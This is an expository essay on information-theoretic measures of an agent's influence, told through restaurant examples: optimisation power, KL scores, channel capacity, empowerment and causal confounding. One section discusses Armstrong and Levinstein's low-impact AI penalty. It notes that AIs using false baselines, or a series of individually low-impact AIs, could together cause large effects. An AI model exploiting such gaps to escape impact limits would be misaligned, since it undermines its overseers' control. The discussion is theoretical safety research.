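An agent can affect the world without doing anything, so removing the agent isn't the same as having it do nothing. In the table, exactly 1 bit of the soup-lover's 1.097 comes from sitting in a chair that would have been empty half the time, and only the other 0.097 comes from the preference. The world without the agent is the right baseline for measuring what difference the agent's existence makes, but it misleads when the agent's mere presence causes the outcome. Suppose a chef recognises a food critic and always sends her soup, though she prefers salad. If anyone else at her table would have had soup half the time, the critic scores 1 bit for soup, even though she would be served soup whatever she preferred.

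It can also be unclear what the agent's absence means. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asks whether the matter that makes up the agent should disappear, stay but not act, or never have existed. He finds the question easier to answer for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

A uniform distribution gives every option the same probability, so it compares an agent with blind chance. The options can be outcomes or actions. If they are outcomes, and a kitchen lists twenty dishes but only ever serves soup, every diner scores $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, including those who wanted something else. Printing twenty more dishes on the menu adds another bit. If the options are actions, the score is zero whenever the kitchen ignores orders, which is more sensible. This score is also the same in every town, because it doesn't depend on how many people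 prefer soup.

However, random actions can be worse than no action. In the comments on Altair's post, one reader proposes a baseline in which random noise replaces an AI's output. This would separate skill from physical power, so a paralysed person wouldn't count as less capable just because their arms don't move. Another reader objects that a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still. An agent with powerful equipment could therefore score highly against this baseline just by not wrecking its surroundings.

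Uniform baselines remain common in theoretical work on AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution over an agent's policies, or rules for choosing actions, and uses an "optimization pressure" parameter to control how far the agent may depart from it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) allows any starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability, and an agent with zero optimising power leaves that distribution unchanged. If there are finitely many states, giving each one a nonzero probability rules out infinite scores.

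### Optimisation power

None of these baselines tells us whether a shift is in the direction the agent wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, proposed a measure that does take this into account, which he called optimisation power. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and asks how likely it was, without any optimisation, that something at least as good would happen:

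$$\mathrm{OP}(o) = -\log_2 \sum_{o' \succeq o} \bar P(o')$$

Here $o' \succeq o$ means that the agent likes $o'$ at least as much as $o$, and $\bar P$ is the default distribution. If an agent reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, the default probability of doing at least that well is 1/4, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

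The log-ratio score treats the second-best outcome differently. If the agent makes that outcome certain, its probability rises from 1/8 to 1, so the score is 3 bits. Making the worst outcome certain would also score 3 bits, even though that outcome has zero optimisation power.

To score an action that can lead to several outcomes, mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, averages optimisation power over them. (The name is Matt MacDermott's username on the forum LessWrong.) If $P(o)$ is the probability of each outcome after the action, the average is

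$$\text{OP} = \sum_o P(o)\log_2\frac{1}{\bar P(\text{at least as good as } o)}$$

The KL score averages $\log_2 (P(o)/\bar P(o))$, where $P(o)$ is the new probability of outcome $o$ and $\bar P(o)$ is its baseline probability. Optimisation power replaces $\bar P(o)$ with the baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as $o$, so it needs the agent's preference ordering. It also replaces the numerator $P(o)$ with 1. The two averages are equal if the agent makes its single favourite outcome certain.

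For a soup-lover in the two-dish restaurant, with a baseline of 0.5 for each dish, soup has an optimisation power of 1 bit and salad has zero:

| Kitchen | Probability of soup | KL score | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the dish ordered 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.173 | 0.74 |
| Ignores orders | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Delivers the other dish 80% of the time | 0.26 | 0.173 | 0.26 |

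Unlike the KL score, optimisation power distinguishes the helpful kitchen from the contrary one. But it is positive on average even if the kitchen ignores orders, because diners sometimes get what they want by luck. With eight equally likely dishes, a diner with no influence averages 1.09 bits. We therefore need to compare an agent's optimisation power with the default's average before treating it as evidence of control.

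Yudkowsky interprets the measure as how surprised someone would be by an outcome if they believed no optimiser was present, and therefore treats highly optimised outcomes as strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on his post compares this to a common mistake with p-values. The inference also depends on how likely the outcome would be with an optimiser present. For example, if every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though its default probability is only 1 in 1,024.

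The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for the KL score. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to take their own abilities as the baseline, so solutions they find obvious don't impress them. He thinks this is one reason people call machines unintelligent. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that working out the default distribution is essentially the whole problem. That seems to me to be where the difficulty lies, since the rest of the calculation is just arithmetic once we know how likely a taco is by default.

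### Why the requirements lead back to expected utility

A preference ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three dishes might be almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst, and its optimisation power is the same either way. A utility function adds this information by giving each outcome a number, chosen so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so a good measure shouldn't depend on them.

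This rules out some simple proposals. Altair tentatively suggests dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute size. If soup is worth 1 and salad 0, the analogous calculation for the soup-lover gives (0.74 − 0.5)/0.5, a gain of 48%. If we add 10 to both utilities, which changes no preference, the gain falls to 2.3%. John Wentworth proposes converting utilities into probabilities and counting bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that an action's extra bits then equal its extra expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits.

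The post also tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. It takes the share of the default's expected utility above that minimum that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and the score is minus the logarithm of that share. Units and zero points cancel, but the score depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose three dishes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 1 and 2. Getting the best one scores $-\log_2(2/3)$, or 0.58 bits. Adding a disaster worth −1,000 with probability zero raises the score to 1.58 bits. The score is then close to Yudkowsky's measure, because the differences between the dishes are negligible next to the disaster. The post describes the problem as the score becoming arbitrarily low, which doesn't follow from the formula.

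In a second post, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, set out seven requirements for a measure that takes a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function:

1. Small changes in any of the three change the measure only slightly (continuity).
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
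4. The measure is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher measure (strict monotonicity).
6. If a coin toss decides between two achieved distributions, the measure for the gamble is the average of their two measures (convex-linearity).
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The first six requirements can hold together, but only if the measure is expected utility with a different zero and unit. The sixth requires the measure to be an average of numbers attached to the outcomes, and the fifth requires this average to rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the original utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the default's expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose. If the unit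 is the gap between the best and worst dish, the soup-lover's score is 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24, which isn't in bits and contains no information beyond the probabilities.

The conflict is therefore with the seventh requirement, which is informal, as the two authors acknowledge. They call their result moderately strong evidence, since some subtler choice of unit might still prove interesting. They also consider whether utility functions already measure optimisation directly and need no counterpart to Shannon's theory.

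Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the first, fourth and fifth. It fails the fifth, for example, when three equally likely dishes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An even gamble between the best and worst dishes has a lower expected utility than getting the middle dish for certain (2 against 3), but a higher optimisation power (0.79 bits against 0.58).

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

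Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal requirements. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals, and credits the agent with the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, default distribution $p$ and achieved distribution $q$, the score for an improvement is

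$$\min_{p'} D(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{over all } p' \text{ with expected utility at least that of } q$$

If the agent lowers expected utility below the default, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the smallest disturbance that would restore it, $\min D(q \,\|\, p')$. The soup-lover scores 0.189 bits with the helpful kitchen, zero with the kitchen that ignores orders, and −0.173 bits with the contrary kitchen.

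The minimum removes credit for wasted effort. Suppose a diner cares only about getting soup, which arrives half the time. The rest of the time, the diner gets green salad or bean salad with equal probability. If the diner ensures that the salad is always green, the KL score is 0.5 bits. Garrabrant's measure gives zero, because the diner is no better off.

Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, however, so single outcomes have no scores of their own. If a coin toss sends the soup-lover to either the helpful kitchen or the one that ignores orders, the probability of soup is 0.62 and the score is 0.043 bits, less than half the average of the two kitchens' scores, 0.189 and zero. The KL score isn't convex-linear either, since its log-ratio score for soup depends on how probable soup has become as well as on whether it arrives. Garrabrant's measure also reverses the order of the two distributions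 in the KL score. As a result, a diner who makes soup certain, when the default gave soup and salad equal chances, has an infinite score, because the default allows salad and no equally good distribution does. Yudkowsky's measure gives this diner 1 bit.

### Comparing a world with an AI to a world without it

The same kind of comparison can serve to limit an agent's influence. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

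$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ is a penalty for affecting the world and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. The baseline is the world in which the AI never comes on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the signal that activates the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the probable future given that the signal got through, $X$, with the probable future given that it didn't, $\neg X$.

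Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, but mention that a causal comparison might be better. The two approaches should agree if only chance in the gas decides whether the signal gets through, for the same reason that a randomised trial reveals causal effects.

KL divergence fails here in the same way as it did for the silent diner. A world where the AI is on has probability zero if the AI is off, and vice versa, so the divergence is infinite however little the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world only by a long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same measurements $V$ count as the same. The list must leave out anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use. One possible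 penalty is then the largest change in the probability of any set of measurements:

$$R = \max_V \,\lvert P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\rvert$$

This penalty is always finite, but it can miss large effects that are spread over many possibilities. Suppose a million sets of measurements are equally likely without the AI, and the AI rules out half of them. No single probability changes by more than one in a million, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 1 bit.

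Probabilities do help with chaotic effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and so swings a close election. The actual consequences are huge, but the AI couldn't have predicted them, so the breakfast hardly changes the probability of either election result and counts as low impact.

An AI with no impact would be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to permit selected effects. One is to compare only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose an AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and a random pick is used if the AI is off. The AI must make the world after its successful pick resemble the world after a lucky random pick. It is not penalized for raising the probability of success from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, a log-ratio score of almost 10 bits.

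Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes uses a deliberately false baseline. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Each AI considers only the possibility that the other is off, in which case the laser misses whatever coordinate it supplies. Both therefore count as low impact, and together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein also recognise that the same reasoning can be dangerous, because a series of AIs, each with a low impact by its own baseline, could have a large impact together.

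## Mutual information, channel capacity and empowerment

A KL score belongs to a single preference. In the town where 90% of diners prefer soup, it is 0.008 bits for the soup preference and 0.569 bits for the salad preference, and neither number describes how much preferences matter at the restaurant overall. For that we can average the scores, counting each preference in proportion to the share of people who hold it:

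$$\sum_v p(v)\,K(v) = \sum_{v,o} p(v)\,P(o \mid do(v))\,\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid do(v))}{\bar P(o)}$$

If preference and outcome have no confounder, this average is the mutual information between them. Without confounding, $P(o \mid do(v))$ equals $P(o \mid v)$, and multiplying it by $p(v)$ gives the joint probability $P(v,o)$. The baseline, which averages $P(o \mid v')$ over the population, becomes the ordinary probability $P(o)$. After these substitutions the average is

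$$\sum_{v,o} P(v,o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid v)}{P(o)} = \sum_{v,o} P(v,o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(v,o)}{P(v)\,P(o)} = I(V;O)$$

When preferences are evenly split, both score 0.173 bits, so the mutual information is also 0.173 bits. In the soup-loving town, it is 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.569 = 0.064 bits.

Any other baseline gives a higher average. For a baseline $q$, the average KL divergence is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,D\big(P(O \mid do(v)) \,\|\, q\big) = I(V;O) + D(\bar P \,\|\, q)$$

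and the last term is never negative. If we compare the soup-loving town's diners with a 50–50 baseline, for example, each preference scores 0.173 bits, and so does the average. Only 0.064 bits of this come from differences between diners. The other 0.109 bits come from the fact that the town as a whole eats more soup than the baseline.

### From mutual information to capacity

Mutual information depends on the mix of preferences as well as on the kitchen. With the same kitchen, it falls to 0.007 bits when 99% of diners prefer soup and to zero when everyone does. To describe the channel without reference to any particular town, we can take the largest value that any mix produces:

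$$C = \max_{p(v)} I(V;O)$$

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve. The channel from preference to dish treats soup and salad symmetrically, so an even split between them achieves the capacity, which is 0.173 bits. The channel from order to dish has a capacity of 0.278 bits. The difference of 0.105 bits is lost when diners misread the menu, and the kitchen cannot recover it later.

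Shannon showed that capacity is also the highest rate at which a message can be sent reliably. If a group of diners wants to send a message to someone who sees only the dishes, a suitable code spanning many orders lets them send up to about 278 bits per 1,000 orders with as few errors as they like.

An even split isn't always best. For example, a second kitchen always sends soup to people who order it, but runs out of salad half the time and sends soup instead. The table gives the KL score of each order for three mixes of customers.

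| Share ordering salad | KL score, soup order | KL score, salad order | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.074 | 1.198 | 0.186 |
| 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 50% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |

The maximum is at 40%, where the two scores are equal. If one order scored higher than the other, giving it a little more weight would raise the mutual information, so the mix would not be optimal. At the optimum, every input with a positive probability therefore has a KL score equal to the capacity, and every input with zero probability has a score at or below it. If this kitchen also accepted "surprise me" and tossed a coin to decide which of the two orders to process, that option would score only 0.011 bits against the optimal baseline. The best mix would therefore never use it, and the capacity would stay at 0.322 bits.

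### The smallest worst case

The equal scores lead to a second description of capacity, in which no input probabilities appear:

$$C = \min_q \max_v D\big(P(O \mid do(v)) \,\|\, q\big)$$

Here we choose a single baseline distribution $q$ over outcomes and find the input whose outcome distribution diverges most from it. Capacity is the smallest value this largest divergence can take over all choices of $q$. For the kitchen that runs out of salad, the best baseline is 80% soup and 20% salad, and both orders have a divergence of 0.322 bits from it. A baseline of 75% soup is closer to the salad order but raises the soup order's divergence to 0.415 bits. A baseline of 90% soup raises the salad order's divergence to 0.737 bits.

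The proof has two parts. First, no baseline can bring the largest score below $C$. The largest score is at least the average score under any mix of inputs, and we have seen that this average is never less than the mix's mutual information, whatever the baseline. The best mix has mutual information $C$, so the largest score is at least $C$. Second, the outcome distribution produced by that mix is a baseline that achieves $C$, because no input scores more than $C$ against it.

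We can picture each input's outcome distribution as a point and the capacity as the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the points. The picture is loose because KL divergence, unlike a true distance, isn't symmetric. For the clerk who records dishes, $C$ is the average waste per dish for the customer's worst-case order, when the code is chosen to make that waste as small as possible.

Capacity thus determines its own baseline, so we don't have to choose one arbitrarily as we do for a KL score. Even a robot that belongs to no population has a capacity. We still have to decide which inputs and outcomes to include, and the mix of inputs that maximizes mutual information may be nothing like how anyone behaves.

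### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire proposed channel capacity as a general measure of an agent's control. In *Empowerment*, they sought a quantity that any organism could usefully increase, whatever its body or surroundings. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and having more of each gives them more options. Players of the board game Othello similarly try to keep many moves available.

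Suppose the agent and its surroundings are in state $r$, and the agent carries out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$. Let $S_{t+n}$ be what its sensors register after the last one. The agent's $n$-step empowerment in that state is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid r)$$

The whole sequence of actions counts as one input, which the agent picks in advance and carries out without reacting to anything. Feedback can increase empowerment, but it requires a different calculation. The output includes only what the agent can perceive. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly.

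Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence the outcome, while the KL score measures the influence of a preference. A preference that affects the outcome only through a sequence of actions chosen in advance can't have more influence than the actions do. The diner's order has a capacity of 0.278 bits, so the diner's preference can have at most that much influence, however well the diner chooses what to order.

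Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, make the causal part of the definition explicit. The channel probabilities must describe what happens when someone sets the actions from outside. Records of ordinary behaviour can supply these probabilities only if we can rule out common causes and any influence of the sensor readings on the actions. Maximising over inputs doesn't make the measure causal, since we can also calculate a capacity from misleading correlations.

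In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach:

$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable outcomes})$$

When the actions fully determine the outcome, the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, even if it has thousands of ways of acting.

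An experiment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, shows how the measure responds to an object nearby. An agent on an infinite square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and it perceives its own position. In five steps it has 3,125 possible action sequences but can reach only 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. The experimenters then put a box on the grid:

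| Box | Agent perceives the box's position | Agent doesn't perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in place | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so empowerment falls slightly as the agent gets closer to it. Perceiving the box makes no difference, because its position never changes. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it ends up, empowerment rises near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, the gain disappears, even though the agent moves the box just as far. Empowerment is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent changes the world when the agent doesn't perceive some of the changes.

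Klyubin and colleagues also showed that an agent's sensor can limit its empowerment. They kept the sensor fixed and used simulated evolution to design the agent's movements. The sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave the agent's rough direction from a signal source, so no set of movements could give more than $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Near the source, four kinds of movement were enough to reach this limit in four time steps. Further away, the agent couldn't travel far enough to change its direction from the source much, and the best designs reached only 2.8 bits.

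### Why not weight all actions equally?

Using equal input probabilities can underestimate an agent's influence, though it avoids the work of finding the best ones. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, which suggests that the agent has almost no influence. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose either state with certainty.

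The problem grows as the action sequences get longer. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with a trap state that the agent can't leave. From a neighbouring state, the agent can choose between two distinct results in one step, and equal weighting and capacity both give 1 bit. With five steps the agent has 32 possible sequences, but most of them end in the trap. Equal weighting then gives only about 0.19 bits, while capacity remains at 1 bit because the agent can still ensure either of two results.

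A larger example is a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers on a five-by-five grid, where each movement has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The taxi's three-step empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it also rose near a waiting passenger and, with the passenger on board, near the destination. In these places the taxi gains an additional way to affect its world. A taxi driver would also want to go there, although the calculation included no fares or instructions.

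An agent that maximises empowerment can find useful places by itself, but this depends on those places also offering many options. If the goal is somewhere with few options, the agent will stay away from it, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In a noisy world we can't just count outcomes, and a formula for the best input probabilities is rarely available. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for finding them in 1972. It uses the fact that KL scores are equal at the optimum, and shifts probability toward the inputs whose scores are too high:

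1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate the resulting baseline, and the KL score of each sequence against it.
3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its KL score, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the mutual information barely changes.

For the kitchen that runs out of salad, the algorithm starts with equal probabilities for the two orders, which gives KL scores of 0.415 bits for soup and 0.208 bits for salad. It multiplies the probability of ordering soup by 1.333 and the probability of ordering salad by 1.155. After rescaling, the probabilities are 53.6% and 46.4%, and the mutual information has risen from 0.311 to 0.317 bits. Further rounds bring the probabilities closer to 60% and 40%, and the mutual information closer to the capacity of 0.322 bits.

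The minimax result lets us bound the capacity at any stage. The capacity is at least the current mutual information and at most the highest current KL score. After one round, it must therefore lie between 0.317 and 0.381 bits.

The starting probabilities can be unequal, but none can be zero, because multiplication can never make a zero positive. The number of sequences is a more serious limitation. Five actions allow 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten steps. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states estimates the KL scores from random samples, and the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Researchers who work with longer sequences usually use learned approximations instead.

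### Actual and potential influence

Mutual information, calculated with the real input probabilities, measures how much influence a variable has in practice, while capacity measures how much it could have. For preferences in the soup-loving town, mutual information is 0.064 bits and capacity is 0.173 bits.

Janzing and colleagues call these factual and potential influence. They prefer mutual information as a measure of causal strength because capacity may depend heavily on inputs that almost never occur, and the effects of those inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Suppose we have records of 2,000 orders at the original kitchen, two for fish and the rest split evenly between soup and salad. Both of the people who ordered fish got it, and nobody else did. The fish orders raise the estimated capacity from 0.278 to about 1.15 bits, because fish appears to be a perfectly reliable option,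 but they raise the mutual information only to 0.289 bits. If those two people got fish by luck, the capacity estimate is far too high, while the mutual information estimate is only slightly off.

Observational data contains few examples of rare inputs, which is a good reason to distrust capacity estimates based on it, though capacity can still be more useful than mutual information for some purposes. A fire extinguisher that nobody has used has had no actual influence on fires, but someone deciding whether to keep it wants to know what it could do. A simulator or controlled experiment also removes most of the statistical problem, because we can try the rare inputs as often as we like.

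Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. Someone who believes that a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing works may have 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the lights but no objective empowerment. The reverse happens when a person doesn't know that a button works.

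They illustrate changes in empowerment with a simulated maze shaped like a T. Cheese is in one arm and an electric shock in the other, with equal probability. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is, and once it enters an arm it can't leave. Its empowerment over its next observation takes three values:

- **Before it moves, 1 bit.** Left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent can't distinguish them by their effects. Its only effective choice is between entering an arm and visiting the cue.
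- **In an arm, 0 bits.** Every action leads to the same observation.
- **After visiting the cue, 1.585 bits.** The agent now expects a different observation from each of its three actions, and $\log_2 3 = 1.585$.

The whole increase comes from what the agent learns, because the cue doesn't move the cheese or open any doors. An observer who knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits from the start. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that average empowerment is highest when the calculation uses the exact state of the world, and lowest when it uses only the average effects of actions over all states. An agent that partly recognises its situation has an average empowerment in between. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two buttons turns a lamp on and which turns it off, the buttons give 1 bit of control to someone who knows how the toss came out and none to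 someone who doesn't.

The maze results also depend on which observations we count. A standard software version of the maze records the agent's position, its reward and the cue separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations from the start, if only because the agent sees itself in a different place, so empowerment starts at its maximum. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze to avoid this, and suggest calculating empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about. That seems sensible, but empowerment was attractive partly because it needed no information about what the agent wants, and this change gives that up.

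Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment from actual empowerment, in which the agent's goals restrict the actions it might take. They borrow an example from Daniel Polani, one of the originators of empowerment. A footballer with the ball can send it in many directions and so has high potential empowerment. But a player who wants to score and is in front of an open goal has only one real option, so actual empowerment is low. In the maze, an agent that always wants cheese has zero actual empowerment, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

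This agent still seems to have some control, even though its actions carry no information, because its preference never varies. If we make it equally likely to want the cheese or the shock, it visits the cue and then gets whichever it wants. The mutual information between preference and outcome is then 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely preferences. A measure of control over outcomes should therefore compare outcomes under different preferences, even if the agent has only ever had one.

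### Do people notice controllable variety?

A lever that does the same thing however it is moved and a lever that does something random both have zero capacity. High capacity requires both variety and reliability. Developmental psychologists have long suspected that people are sensitive to this combination from an early age. In studies from the 1970s, experimenters tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In related studies, babies kept producing an effect even when they had largely stopped watching it. They smiled when the effect followed their own movements, but not when it happened independently of them.

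In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines turn a star into another star. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. The first machine produced the same size of star whichever slot the experimenter used, the second produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced random sizes. The capacity from slot to size is zero for the first and third machines and $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, for the second. Participants saw three results from every slot, and all the stars stayed on the screen so nobody had to remember them.

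The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. Of the children, 46% chose the new slot on the second machine, as did 81% of adults, against a chance level of one third. The random machine was tried by 20% of children and 5% of adults. Participants also had to apply the pattern to a new object by making hats of particular sizes. Children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Both groups could also transfer the pattern from size to the brightness of light bulbs.

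These tasks show that people can recognise and use a controllable relation, but not that they value control for its own sake, because the second machine was often the best tool for the job. A better test came at the end, when participants chose a machine to keep. For "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. For play, 59% of adults chose it but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both groups were more interested in the random machine for play than for work. So the preference for control was strongest when participants expected to make something, and children showed no clear preference for it when they only wanted to play. Perhaps a fully predictable machine soon becomes boring.

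In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, every machine produced variety, but participants could control only some of it. On one machine, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random. The other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For making things brighter, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. Yiu and colleagues therefore showed that even children can ignore conspicuous variation they can't control, at least when they know which feature matters.

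### Certain and possible results

Capacity is higher when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, but people may disagree about how much reliability matters. Suppose there are two rooms, and in each a gold coin will appear in one of eight places. In the first room, you have two actions, each of which leads to one particular place for certain. In the second, you also have two actions, but each leads at random to one of two places, so you could reach four places in total. Both rooms have a capacity of 1 bit, because the two actions never lead to the same place. If you can choose your action after seeing where the coin is, you also have the same 25% chance of getting it in either room. Neither measure settles whether the first room's reliability or the second room's wider reach gives you more control.

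Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, propose a measure called degree-$\ell$ empowerment, which allows for either answer. They define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. For each place an agent might want to reach, the measure takes the highest probability of getting there with any single action. The parameter $\ell$ sets how much certain results count relative to merely possible ones when these probabilities are combined. The first room scores higher when $\ell$ is above 1, and the second when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the measure is equivalent to maximising expected reward, and the rooms score the same.

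In an experiment on what people prefer, 71 participants each completed 132 trials. On each trial, they saw two rooms like these, drawn from a set of 12 on three-by-three grids, and chose the one in which they would rather collect gold. The rooms differed in the number of actions and in how unpredictable each action was. Participants knew that, after they chose a room, the experimenter would pick the best available action for wherever the coin appeared.

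Degree-$\ell$ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 participants and predicted more than 80% of those choices. For another 17, the number of available actions was a better predictor, and the remaining four fitted neither rule. About two thirds of the 50 had values of $\ell$ below 1, so they preferred having many possible results, and a third had values above 1, so they preferred certainty. None had a value of 1. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain a preference between the two rooms described above, because each offers the same prize with the same probability. People seem to differ in what they count as control, and Shannon's capacity misses this difference because it treats those rooms as equal.

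Participants also completed questionnaires about their tolerance of uncertainty and their "locus of control", which is how far they believe their lives depend on their own actions rather than on luck or other people. Modirshanechi and colleagues extracted four patterns from the answers. One of these, which accounted for only 11% of the variation in the answers, had a correlation of 0.45 with the logarithm of $\ell$. People who believed more strongly in their own influence tended to have lower values of $\ell$, and so gave more weight to what was merely possible. The researchers say they need more data to examine this relationship properly.

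## Observed dependence and the effects of intervention

None of the restaurants so far had a confounder, so observing the diners gave the same probabilities as setting their preferences would have. At another restaurant, the kitchen ignores orders and serves soup all winter and salad all summer. The season also affects tastes, with 90% of diners preferring soup in winter and 90% preferring salad in summer. If the two seasons are equally long, diners who prefer soup get it 90% of the time, and the observed mutual information between preference and dish is 0.531 bits. That is about three times the 0.173 bits at the original restaurant, where the kitchen usually followed orders.

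Yet preferences have no influence here at all. If we set a diner's preference to soup, the season stays as it was, so soup arrives only if it happens to be winter:

$$P(\text{soup} \mid do(\text{prefers soup})) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 for a diner whose preference we set to salad. Both KL scores are therefore zero, and so is their average.

*Directed Information* (2026), a monograph on information measures for processes with feedback, measures the gap between observing and intervening with a KL divergence, $D(P(O \mid v) \,\|\, P(O \mid do(v)))$, averaged over $v$. In the seasonal kitchen this gap is 0.531 bits, so confounding accounts for all of the observed dependence. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) measures how strongly two variables are confounded with the same kind of divergence, rescaled to lie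 between 0 and 1.

Mutual information can also lead someone to change the wrong variable. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, describe an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the temperature and on advertising. The temperature also affects how many people wear shorts. In their model, shorts carry 0.56 bits of information about sales, while advertising carries only 0.41. An owner who relied on these figures would try to get more people to wear shorts, which would not affect sales.

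### Influence that observation misses

Conversely, an action can affect an outcome and have almost no correlation with it. A cruise control keeps a car at a set speed by opening the throttle uphill and closing it downhill. The throttle affects the speed, but if the controller works well, the speed hardly varies and so has almost no correlation with the throttle. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller like this. Its output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the outside disturbance (the hills, in the case of a car), although the disturbance affected the output only through the controlled variable, which was not correlated with either.

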